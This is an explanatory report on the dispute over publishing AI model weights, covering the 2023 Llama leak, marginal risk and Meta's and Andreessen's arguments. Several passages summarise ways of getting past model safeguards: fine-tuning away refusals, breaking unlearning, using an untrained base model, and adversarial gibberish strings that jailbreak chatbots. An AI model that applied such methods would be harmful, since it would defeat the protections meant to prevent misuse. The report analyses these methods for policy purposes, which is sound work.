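# Open model weights and the line between AI safety advocates and accelerationists

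## What open weights are and what the dispute is supposed to show

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. A chatbot's language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and together with a fairly small amount of code they are enough to run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users can reach the model only through an app or a programming interface, which lets other software send it requests.

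Since March 2023, when the weights of Meta's language model Llama leaked, people have argued heatedly over whether developers should publish model weights. Journalists often divide people in debates about AI into those who want to slow it down for fear of catastrophe and those who want to speed it up. Open weights look like the clearest case of that split, with the first group wanting to keep weights private and the second wanting to release them. This picture may be right, but it is a claim about who believes what, which can be checked against the record of the disputes.

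### What a download gives and what the developer loses

Training is the expensive part. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training Meta's Llama 2 series took 3.3 million hours on specialised chips, or about $6 million at early-2024 rental prices. Leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts. Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the result of that spending for free, though running the largest models still takes expensive hardware.

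A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. A programmer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small amount of data to change how it behaves, for example to improve its performance in a language the developer neglected. Safety researchers also benefit from open release, because some work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, needs direct access to the weights.

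The same access lets people remove the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of harmful examples can undo that training. Some developers have tried to make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, but researchers have broken the best of these methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data holds up much better, but a model trained that way can still use dangerous information that someone gives it later.

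Modifying a very large model takes skill and computing power, but Tse and colleagues point out that once one capable group strips the safeguards and posts the altered copy, ordinary users only have to download it.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that when something goes wrong with a closed model, its developer can monitor use, update the safety filters, cut off a customer or shut the model down. Publishing the weights gives up nearly all of this control. The developer can no longer see what people ask, ban their accounts or recall the copies they have downloaded. It can issue a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Websites that host models can take a file down, which stops many casual users, and companies that rent out computing power can do some monitoring on the developer's behalf. Neither helps much against a determined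 person who already has a copy. Most of the arguments for caution rest on the fact that a developer can always release a model's weights later but can never withdraw them once they are out.

The distinction between open and closed models is not sharp. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning, which customers can use to override a model's refusals. There are also stages between open and closed, since a developer may give vetted researchers access first and publish the weights months later, or never.

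Many people say "open source" when they mean open weights. In software, open source means that anyone may read, change and pass on the code. The equivalent for AI would include the training code and data, which most developers who publish weights keep private. Without these, outsiders can use a model but can't rebuild it or check what went into it. Meta's Llama models also come with a licence that restricts their use. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that such terms have much effect, citing allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. The weights therefore matter more than the licence when assessing risk.

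### Marginal risk

People who misuse an open model might have done the same harm without it, so the possibility of misuse does not establish how much harm the release causes. Marginal risk is the usual term for the risk an open release adds beyond what closed models, the internet and other existing tools already allow.

In an invented country, fraudsters trick 1,000 pensioners a year using search engines, template letters and closed chatbots that sometimes refuse to help. A company then publishes an open-weight model. The next year the fraudsters write every letter with it and trick 1,030 people, and nothing else has changed. The marginal risk of the release is 30 victims a year, even though the model had a part in all 1,030 cases.

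The answer depends on the comparison. If the toll was 800 before chatbots existed, the same model adds 230 compared with that period. It also depends on what defenders do. If banks use the model to spot fraudulent letters and the toll falls to 980, the release has reduced the risk. Small increases also add up. Ten releases that each add 30 victims bring the toll to 1,300, although a reviewer of any one of them could accurately report an increase of 3 percent or less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns against judging releases one at a time.

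Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure in which an analyst names the threat and the attacker, establishes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of the risk that open models add, asks how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions. The choice of what to compare open models with soon became central to the argument over a 2023 experiment on Llama 2 and pandemic viruses. Kapoor's co-authors included many academics, as well as staff of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Several of the people who put the burden of proof on those claiming added risk therefore worked for organisations with a stake in openness, though that is no reason to reject the procedure.

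The procedure doesn't weigh added risk against benefits, and it can't count dangers nobody has thought of. A footnote excludes scenarios in which AI takes over. Tse and colleagues also leave out loss of control, a future in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer stop them, because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. So the standard way of measuring the danger of open weights mostly covers misuse, while the fear that sets many safety advocates apart is of losing control of AI. A person could think advanced AI will probably end in disaster and still think that publishing a particular model's weights adds very little to the danger. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it was still unclear in August 2026 how much danger open models will add compared with closed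 ones.

### The two labels

In this report, a safety advocate is someone who thinks advanced AI could cause catastrophe and wants its development or release constrained for that reason. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects that AI much smarter than people, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone, and who wants the research stopped. Others are much milder. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked in 2023 for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote its framework for open models jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights. They all worry that the power of AI systems is growing faster than anyone's ability to make them do what people want. Opponents call them "doomers" or "decels".

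Accelerationists think faster AI development is good and oppose most constraints on it. Some belong to effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon helped start under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Verdon thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe that ends humanity's future is zero or close to it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Most accelerationists distrust government, and they support open release because they think the best protection against a dangerous AI is many good ones controlled by many different people. On that view, a closed model is itself a hazard because it concentrates power.

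Many people in the disputes over weights are neither safety advocates nor accelerationists, including some of the sharpest critics of both groups. Academics want models to study, start-ups want a cheap product to build on, and governments want a domestic industry.

### The Torres–Gebru claim and Brennan's reply

Two of those critics hold that safety advocates and accelerationists are much closer than they look. Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the milieu they now attack, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group seven ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are versions of the hope that technology will remake human beings and carry their descendants into space. Rationalism is a community devoted to better reasoning, effective altruism is one devoted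 to doing the most good, and longtermism gives great moral weight to the far future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's institute, DAIR, traces the ambition to build human-level AI back through these ideas to twentieth-century eugenics.

Torres applied the idea to the two camps in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, written after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Torres wrote that on a map of ideologies five feet across, the two would be about an inch apart, and both would be some three feet from the people who study the harms AI does now. Both want a vast civilisation spread across the galaxies and expect AI to build it, so Torres concludes that the quarrel is a family dispute. Yudkowsky's institute also began with the stated mission of accelerating progress towards AI. Rob Bensinger, who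 works there, once joked that a "doomer" is someone who is e/acc about everything except things like nuclear weapons, bioweapons and AI-enabled warfare.

In the same essay, though, Torres lists differences between the two sides and says they are not trivial. The two sides disagree about how likely catastrophe is, whether governments should regulate AI, and whether to publish advanced systems openly.

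Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants part of this. Yudkowsky and Andreessen can argue with each other only because both assume that AI is among the most important technologies there will ever be and that the future will soon get very strange. Brennan compares this to a medieval peasant looking at American politics and noticing how much Republicans and Democrats have in common, such as elections and equal laws. Telling the peasant about liberal democracy would be useful, but it wouldn't explain who wins or why anyone cares. Brennan argues that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of the people in it. Someone can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, and many people who work in AI have never heard of these ideologies.

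Torres replied in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* that they had never claimed all these people think alike, and that the feuds show the "narcissism of small differences", the tendency of closely related groups to magnify their differences. On this account, Yudkowsky and Verdon both want superintelligent AI and differ only in that Yudkowsky first wants to know how to give it human values. Brennan was still unpersuaded in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), saying that Andreessen expects AI to matter about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or end material scarcity for good. Brennan conceded that the two groups hold similar views in many ways and that this contributes to their dislike of each other.

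Torres seems right about the shared history, and Brennan seems right that it settles little about policy. People who want the same distant future can still disagree about whether a particular way of reaching it is safe, and that disagreement matters to those who expect a disaster. They can't decide whether to publish weights now just by agreeing about the distant future, because publishing is a decision about means.

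### Three readings of the disputes

The simplest reading is that there are two opposed camps. If so, knowing a person's camp should be enough to predict their view on release, for any model in any year. Evidence for this reading would be the same people taking the same sides from 2023 to 2026, especially when their position cost them money. Evidence against it would be safety advocates defending a release, accelerationists accepting limits, or people changing sides on weights without changing their minds about catastrophe. The labels have to rest on what a person thinks about catastrophe and about AI development in general. If wanting to restrict open models is what makes someone a safety advocate, the prediction is true by definition.

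On the Torres–Gebru view, AI safety advocates and accelerationists share one ideology, so their disagreement over weights should be shallow and neither side should lose anything over it. Angry words aren't evidence either way, since Torres expects disputes within an ideology to be vicious. Better evidence for the view would be that opponents keep funding and hiring each other, and that what companies release doesn't depend on who wins. Lost business, expensive lobbying, abandoned releases and laws that pass or fail because of the split would all count against it. Both groups could still hope for the same distant future, but such evidence would show that the shared hope doesn't make their present disagreement small.

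Alternatively, positions may be **issue-specific**, varying with how capable the model is, when the question comes up, what policy someone has proposed and what the speaker stands to gain. A person might welcome the release of a weak model and oppose that of a strong one, or reject a licensing law and support compulsory testing. This reading is the easiest to defend but also the easiest to misuse, because almost any inconsistent set of views can be explained as nuance. To be tested, it must predict how views will change. Objections to a release should grow with the model's ability and fade once equally capable models are freely available, and companies should tend to favour rules that suit what they sell. The reading would be weakened if people kept the same position through all those changes, or if their views shifted without following this pattern.

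Commercial interest has to be considered separately from belief throughout. A company that sells access to closed models gains if the law restricts open ones, while a company that gives weights away to weaken its rivals gains if the law leaves them alone. Either may sincerely believe its argument about safety or freedom. But a statement that suits the speaker's business is weak evidence of what the speaker believes, much weaker than a statement that hurts that business.

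## The leak of Meta's Llama weights in March 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced a family of language models called Llama and invited researchers to apply for the weights. Even this limited offer was unusual, because Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were keeping their newest models on their own servers. Meta argued that few researchers could afford to train or run large models, and that this held back work on bias, toxic output and misinformation. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), it said it would decide case by case on applications from academics, government, civil society and industrial laboratories. The licence ruled out commercial use, and the restrictions were meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

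Meta's checks on applicants seem to have been light. In *LLaMA leak and whistleblowing in pre-AGI era*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many safety advocates write, one successful applicant recalled entering "None" in the required field for previous publications. At the end of February, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, offered to bet $100 that the weights would reach a file-sharing network within six months. They got there in about a week, as Clark noted in *Import AI 319* (2023).

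### From application form to torrent

A torrent of the model appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on 3 March, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. A torrent lets people download a file from one another's computers, so no single company can switch it off. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates the post to the evening of Thursday 2 March and attributes it to a user called "llamanon". Someone then filed a request on Meta's page on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to add the torrent to the official material. The request was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently" and included a link to Meta's application form, apparently to make fun of it.

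The leaker had left a personal download link from Meta among the files. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, found it, used it to download the weights directly from Meta's servers, and told others how to do the same. Meta closed the link within two hours. In an interview transcript posted under the username shawwn, Presser says it took him 90 minutes to put up a replacement copy on a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads.

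Meta did not deny the leak. In Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. The company also said it would keep sharing its research (Guzman, 2023, *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*). Meanwhile, it was asking websites to take copies down. On 20 March its agents sent a copyright complaint to GitHub, which applied it to a network of 403 linked projects (GitHub, 2023). By then people had been sharing the weights for more than two weeks.

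### Why a research model mattered outside research

Weaker open models had existed for years, but Llama stood out for how much it could do for its size. Meta had trained fairly small models on a great deal of text, up to 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). *LLaMA* (2023), the paper that came with the release, reported that the version with 13 billion weights outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times larger. A small model trained this way is still expensive to train but cheap to run.

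Programmers soon reduced the memory Llama needed by a method called quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. At 16 bits each, 13 billion weights take up 26 gigabytes, too much for most home computers. Rounding them to 4 bits cuts that to 6.5 gigabytes plus some overhead, but makes the model somewhat less accurate. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Bulgaria, released llama.cpp, a program that does this and runs the result on an ordinary laptop. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, described running the smallest Llama on a laptop that night and the 13-billion version the next morning. Within two more days other people had the smallest model working on a Raspberry Pi, a bare computer the size of a credit card, and on a phone. The laptop version was useful, but the phone took 26 seconds per token, so a hundred-word answer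 would have needed about an hour.

Llama was still awkward to use because it continued a text instead of answering questions. Presser advised starting a sentence about relativity and letting the model finish it. Many early users thought the output was terrible. Presser blamed this partly on Meta's default settings, which didn't stop the model from repeating itself. On 6 March Presser guessed that someone would turn Llama into a proper chatbot within two years at most.

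A group at Stanford University did something close to that in a week. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started from 175 instructions with human-written answers and used one of OpenAI's models to produce 52,000 more for under $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest Llama on these examples in three hours, for under $100. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and those of OpenAI's model 89 times. The test was small, its judges were Alpaca's developers, and Alpaca made up facts more often than OpenAI's model. Tatsunori Hashimoto, a team member, told The Stanford Daily in *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) that much of Alpaca's performance came from Llama, so the $600 covered only the last step in developing a model that Meta had largely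 paid for.

The Stanford team forbade commercial use of Alpaca, put a filter and a hidden watermark on its public demonstration, and asked Meta for guidance before releasing the model's weights. But the team published the data and the recipe, and acknowledged that people who trained their own version could get round the filter. Because of the leak, anyone could now apply the recipe to Llama without Meta's approval. By 29 March, as Willison noted, a project called GPT4All had trained Llama on 800,000 generated examples and was offering the finished chatbot as a 3.9-gigabyte download, which people could use without applying to Meta.

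### Who objected and who was pleased

Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, warned people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" and called open-sourcing such models a terrible idea. (Phishing means tricking people into giving away passwords or money.) Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, was more sympathetic to what Meta had tried to do. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quotes Meserole as saying that the model was now "in the worst place of all", fairly closed to the public but accessible to any criminal who looked for it.

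Clark's view was more mixed than the press coverage suggested. CyberScoop quoted his lines about a "race to the bottom" and about rolling the dice on someone finding a dangerous ability in a widely shared model. In the newsletter itself, Clark added that this wasn't "necessarily bad per se" and that he expected people to do a lot of good science with Llama. Anthropic was building closed models, so only his worries suited its business.

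Many programmers were delighted. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who confirmed that the leaked files matched Meta's official ones, told The Verge that open systems prevent a monopoly by OpenAI and a few others. Presser expected the benefits to outweigh the harms by at least ten to one, because using a language model to do harm takes talent and time that criminals tend to lack. But Presser admitted that a model connected to a telephone could try to cheat grandmothers all day. Willison thought the technology too important for a small group of companies to control, and did not fear that the model on the laptop would take over the world. But Willison also listed spam, romance scams, disinformation and automated radicalisation as real dangers, and pointed out that the limited protection companies had provided was now gone.

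Some people who worked on open models disliked the leak. Stella Biderman directed EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that had published its own models, and feared that breaking Meta's terms would make companies less willing to share. Clément Delangue, who ran Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights. Neither was arguing against open release, but both distinguished between a developer publishing a model and a stranger doing it. Delangue may mostly have wanted to avoid legal trouble.

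Safety advocates on LessWrong disagreed with one another. One commenter said that if a powerful AI leaked, someone would use it to build a murderous machine within an hour, and so preferred that a single party control such a system, whoever it was. Another was unsure whether Llama should exist at all, but thought that since it did, a leak was probably better than keeping it private. This commenter saw three possible dangers from models at Llama's level, and believed that wider access would ease two of them and that the third was minor for now, though it might grow as models improved. In an earlier thread about the release, *Meta open sources LMs competitive with Chinchilla*, Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed that the model would be unimpressive, and someone objected that it could be great for AI safety researchers. When Alpaca appeared, The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have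 a problem* reported that Yudkowsky saw its low price as a threat to companies like OpenAI. His comments were about quality and business, which suggests that the weights themselves hadn't alarmed him.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on behalf of the Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology. In the letter, which appears in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), they accepted that open models allow research that closed models do not, and that open models could stop a few companies from dominating AI. But they complained that Meta should have known the weights would spread and seemed to have made no serious assessment of the consequences. They put "leak" in quotation marks and noted that Meta's chief AI scientist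 had described open models as key to the company's commercial success.

They gave Zuckerberg nine days to answer nine sets of questions. They wanted to know:

- how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and whom it had consulted about the risk;
- what it had done to keep the weights from spreading, and to track their use afterwards;
- what it had done in training to stop Llama from helping with fraud, self-harm or cybercrime;
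- whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's servers instead of handing over the weights;
- whether it had any rule for when a model is too capable, or too large, to make public;
- whether it had trained Llama on its customers' data.

The question about a rule for capable models is the most relevant to later disputes, because it allows for publishing some models and withholding others. The senators did not propose a ban or mention AI escaping human control.

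The senators' evidence was weaker than their questions. They reported that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a son in need of money, while Llama complied. That was a fair criticism of a model with few safeguards, but a swindler can write such a note unaided, so the example shows hardly any marginal risk. Their best case of real abuse was pornographic fakes of real people made with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. They wrote that these fakes feature women 96 percent of the time, but the headline cited in the signed copy from Senator Josh Hawley's office gives 96 percent as the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic.

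### Predicted and documented harms

In a letter three months after the leak, the senators named two things people had done with Llama. Some had used it to write profiles and messages on Tinder, a dating app, and Stanford had withdrawn its Alpaca demonstration after it gave troubling answers. The Tinder use is distasteful but far less serious than a wave of phishing. Taori and colleagues said they withdrew Alpaca because of hosting costs and inadequate filters, and that the demonstration had mostly served its purpose. Neither example supports Ladish's prediction, though the letter was not a survey of crime.

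In the weeks after the leak, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (2023) that people should rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use after a few months. Slightly weaker open models had been available for years, they wrote, without one documented case of malicious use outside a research study. They thought the cost of writing lies or spam had never held criminals back, since the hard part is finding people who will fall for them. They took no position on whether companies should publish weights, but warned that those selling closed models gain from unproven fears.

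Part of Kapoor and Narayanan's reasoning relied on a paper's claim that swindlers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible reply. Jenna Burrell, who had spent years doing field research, objected that the claim was based on thought experiments and that field research didn't support it. Kapoor and Narayanan then added a correction. If swindlers do want to be believed, a model that writes fluent, personal letters is useful to them. Kapoor and Narayanan also thought that personalised conversation was probably the biggest threat from language models, which is close to what Ladish had said.

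Neither the warnings nor the reassurances rested on systematic evidence of how much spam, phishing or fraud people committed with Llama. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because Meta couldn't see what people did with their copies and fraudulent emails aren't labelled with the model used to write them. Kapoor and Narayanan asked companies that host models to publish audits of misuse, but such audits can't cover models run on private laptops. They also wanted social media companies to measure how much machine-written misinformation they carry. That would help more, though a total for all models wouldn't show Llama's share. Even a good count of crimes involving Llama would overstate the risk it added, since criminals were already experimenting with ChatGPT. The flood that Ladish predicted therefore remains unproven, and the scarcity of early reports is only weak evidence that the harm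 was small.

### The leak and the three readings

Reactions to the leak only partly fit the idea of two opposed camps. The Verge divided people into "openers" and "closers", while admitting that this was an oversimplification, and Ladish and Di Ferrante do fall on opposite sides. But the division doesn't match beliefs about catastrophe very well. Ladish and the senators were worried about crime, and the people who worried about catastrophe disagreed with each other. A handful of forum comments can't show how common each view was among safety advocates, only that believing AI was dangerous didn't determine their view of the leak. The reactions barely test the accelerationist half of the prediction, because the hobbyists who welcomed the leak mainly wanted a model of their own and disliked monopolies, and few said whether AI as a whole should go faster.

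The leak is an even weaker test of Torres and Gebru's view that the two sides share one ideology. If they are right, neither side will lose much over the disagreement, but hardly anyone had to give anything up to hold an opinion about Llama.

The issue-specific reading fits the evidence best. The LessWrong commenter who preferred a leak conceded that one of the dangers might grow as models improved, and Clark disliked the incentives behind the release but looked forward to the science. Still, remarks from a few weeks in 2023 can't show whether people would change their views when stronger models arrived, as this reading predicts.

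Reactions to the leak also reveal attitudes more than political programmes, because people were responding to an accident rather than a proposed policy. Someone could be glad to have the weights and still want a law against the next release, or regret the leak and oppose any such law. Meta had chosen a risky way of sharing the weights, and one LessWrong commenter thought it had made a leak inevitable, but another pointed out that an earlier Meta model, available on request in the same way, had never leaked. Critics could argue about a deliberate decision from July 2023, when Meta chose to publish the weights of Llama 2 for commercial use as well as research.

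## The case Meta and Andreessen Horowitz made for open release, 2023–2024

Meta published Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 in three sizes, the largest with 70 billion weights, and let most companies use it commercially for free. In its announcement, Meta (2023) reported more than 100,000 requests for the first Llama and gave two main reasons for opening the second. Meta said businesses and researchers who could never afford to train such a model could now build on one. It also argued that openness was "safer" because many outsiders would test the model and help fix the problems they found.

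Meta's list of supporters included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), according to Converge Digest's *Meta releases Llama 2 LLM* (2023). The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had sat on Meta's board since 2008. Over the next year, the two companies became the best-known American advocates of open weights. They mixed claims about safety, competition and profit, some of which hold up much better than others.

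### Outside testing and the Llama 2 licence

Meta borrowed its safety argument from open-source software. When an outsider finds a security hole in an open-source program, the maintainers can locate the faulty lines, rewrite them and send out an update, but nobody can locate a flaw that way in a model with 70 billion weights.

Outside testing did turn up flaws that developers had missed. In the same month, Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of Vicuna, a chatbot that academics had built from the first Llama, to search for strings of apparent gibberish that made it answer dangerous requests. The strings also worked, to varying degrees, on closed chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Open weights therefore helped researchers find a weakness in closed models, but also gave attackers a way to exploit it.

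Meta's safety work had a gap. The company described "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, only for the versions it had fine-tuned for conversation, but it also published the base model from before that fine-tuning. The organisers of a later protest pointed out in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023) that the base model had no safety training at all. Someone who wanted a model that never refused could therefore use the base model instead of removing the refusals from a fine-tuned one.

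The announcement defended openness for "today's" models or technologies five times but contained no promise about later ones. Zuckerberg made this limit explicit in April 2024, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop publishing weights if a model's abilities changed in kind and release no longer seemed responsible. His position was about particular models, though supporters and critics often treated Meta as committed to openness in general.

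The Llama 2 licence also had commercial limits. A company with more than 700 million monthly users on the release date had to ask Meta for permission, which Meta could refuse. Only a handful of companies were that large, and most of them competed with Meta. One commentator in Robison (2023) thought the clause would encourage cooperation from partners "too big to sue or buy". Meta forbade everyone to use Llama 2 or its output to improve any other language model, which ruled out distillation into a rival's model.

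Meta called Llama open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of that term, disagreed in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, because an open-source licence can't discriminate against particular groups or uses. The dispute matters for the competition argument, since small firms got a powerful free model while the largest rivals, those with more than 700 million users, didn't, and nobody was allowed to use it to train a competing model. Meta relaxed the restriction on training in its *LLAMA 3.1 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* of July 2024, which kept the user limit but let people train other models on Llama's output if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

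### Zuckerberg's essay and LeCun's case

Zuckerberg made Meta's fullest case for open release in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay published with Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. He called the largest version of the model, which had 405 billion weights, the first open model at the level of the best closed ones. He expected AI to develop as operating systems had. Large companies once sold their own closed versions of Unix, but Linux, which anyone could modify, became the standard.

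Zuckerberg was frank about what Meta stood to gain. He resented the fees and rules that Apple, which controls the iPhone, imposes on companies like his, and he didn't want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. If outsiders adopted Llama, they would build tools that made it cheaper and better for Meta. Meta could afford to give its models away because, unlike OpenAI, it didn't rely on selling access to them. The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta’s beef with the open-source AI community* compares the role of openness in Llama's marketing to that of privacy in Apple's, and reports more than 300 million downloads of Llama models.

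This business argument is probably the most convincing part of the essay, and it explains Meta's behaviour without appealing to any principle about openness. But it also implies that Meta will publish weights only while doing so benefits its business. In December 2024, Meta vice president Manohar Paluri told a Fortune conference in San Francisco that it was "ridiculous" to imagine a world where "we enclose AI" (Hays, 2024). By 2026, Willison noted, Meta had released a new model, Muse Spark, that people could use only on Meta's servers. Developers who had chosen Llama to avoid depending on a single supplier could keep their old copies, but they still depended on Meta for better versions.

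Zuckerberg divided the dangers of AI into unintentional harm, including an AI escaping human control, and deliberate misuse. He thought openness made unintentional harm less likely because more people could scrutinise the system. Scrutiny does help, but people can have a model's weights without understanding them, and giving more people a copy doesn't make it easier to control an AI that nobody understands.

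To judge the risk of misuse, he proposed comparing what a model provides with what people can already find through a search engine. This is a version of the marginal risk test, and it was reasonable for Llama 2. He admitted that individuals might one day use AI to cause entirely new kinds of harm. He argued that governments and large companies could then keep lone criminals in check because they would have better AI and far more computing power.

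Zuckerberg's argument that defenders can use their greater computing power to stop misuse is much stronger for fraud than for pandemics. A bank with a strong model can filter out millions of fraudulent messages and can tolerate a few failures. A country facing an engineered virus can't rely on having more computers than the person who made it, because the attacker has to succeed only once, while vaccines take months to make and distribute. The disagreement about open weights is largely about whether future misuse will be more like fraud or a pandemic.

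His last safety argument concerned China. He argued that rival states are good at espionage, a model's weights fit on a small drive, and few technology companies could keep spies out, so closing American models would mostly deprive allies, universities and small firms of them. If China already has a model, publishing it gives China little, but it also gives the model to everyone without the means to steal it, the group that most worries people who fear misuse. Companies can also improve their security.

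Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put more weight on politics. In October 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI, and called that outcome the real catastrophe. He told Time magazine in February 2024 that people would soon get nearly everything they read or learn through AI systems, so a few firms on the American west coast shouldn't control them all. He also thought language models lacked the understanding and ability to plan that human-level intelligence requires, and so considered warnings of extinction premature.

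The argument about power doesn't depend on that last belief, because someone who expects dangerous AI soon can still fear that three companies will own it. But LeCun's reassurance applies only to models with the weaknesses he described, so it can't justify publishing models without them. According to the protest organisers quoted by insideHPC, LeCun wasn't worried about bad actors obtaining even superhuman AI. That is an opponent's summary, but the position it describes goes well beyond what Meta had claimed for "today's" models.

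LeCun also saw a commercial opportunity. He said Llama 2 would "change the landscape of the LLM [large language model] market", The Decoder reported.

### Andreessen's essay

Marc Andreessen's argument was much broader than Meta's. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called the fear that AI will kill everyone a category error, arguing that AI is math and code that people build and control, and that it has no desires. He also complained that nobody had stated the fear in a testable form. He responded to concerns about misuse by saying that most of the feared uses are already illegal and that defenders can use AI too. He thought the real danger was that China would win the race to develop AI.

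On that basis, Andreessen wanted no regulatory barriers to open-source AI, however capable the models became. He wanted this rule to apply to every release, whereas Meta had asked for trust in its judgement about each one. The difference is easy to miss because both recommended the same thing in 2023.

The weakest step in Andreessen's argument is from "AI is mathematics" to "AI has no goals of its own". An AI agent can pursue a goal someone gave it, and do damage along the way, without wanting anything in the human sense. His forecast that AI will save the world is also no easier to test than the forecast he rejects.

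Andreessen explained his opponents' motives with an old story about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they believed alcohol was wicked, and bootleggers because they made money selling it illegally. He counted the sincere safety advocates as Baptists, and company heads who want regulation to keep out competitors as bootleggers.

The same suspicion applies to a16z. Andreessen Horowitz's *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025) describes the firm as a leading investor in open-source AI developers. In December 2023 the firm led a funding round of about €385 million for Mistral, a French company that publishes weights. A Podfriend summary of a 2025 discussion between a16z partners describes open source as "not just ideology, but business strategy". Yet Reilly (2024) names Andreessen as an investor in OpenAI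 as well. The firm therefore had a real financial interest in openness, but a less simple one than Meta's, because it stood to profit whichever kind of model won.

### The letter to President Biden and the "black box"

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and four days later a16z published a letter to him objecting to parts of it. The signatories included Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, LeCun, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. Horowitz later told Axios (2024) that parts of the order, including its approach to open source, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that rules meant to restrain an industry end up protecting its largest companies.

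The order gives that charge little support. Its main requirement, to report safety tests to the government, applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and as written it didn't cover any of the models Meta was giving away. A common rule of thumb estimates training calculations as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. Llama 2 had 70 billion weights and two trillion tokens, which gives about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup>, less than a hundredth of the threshold. The largest Llama 3.1, released a year later, needed about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Officials could lower the threshold, however, and a lower one might have burdened smaller developers.

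The letter also became notorious for claiming that language models were no longer black boxes. Engineers call a system a black box when they can see what goes in and what comes out but not why. Safety advocates argue that language models are black boxes and therefore hard to trust. The signatories answered that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", which they thought ensured the integrity of open-source models. The firm made the same claim to the British Parliament.

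Interpretability research was far from supporting the claim. Had it been true, outsiders could have read a published model much as programmers read code, found anything dangerous and shown that the rest was sound, which would have fixed the weakest part of the case for openness. The field's best-known result that autumn came from Anthropic, which in October 2023 extracted understandable features from a toy language model with one layer, while the largest Llama 2 has 80.

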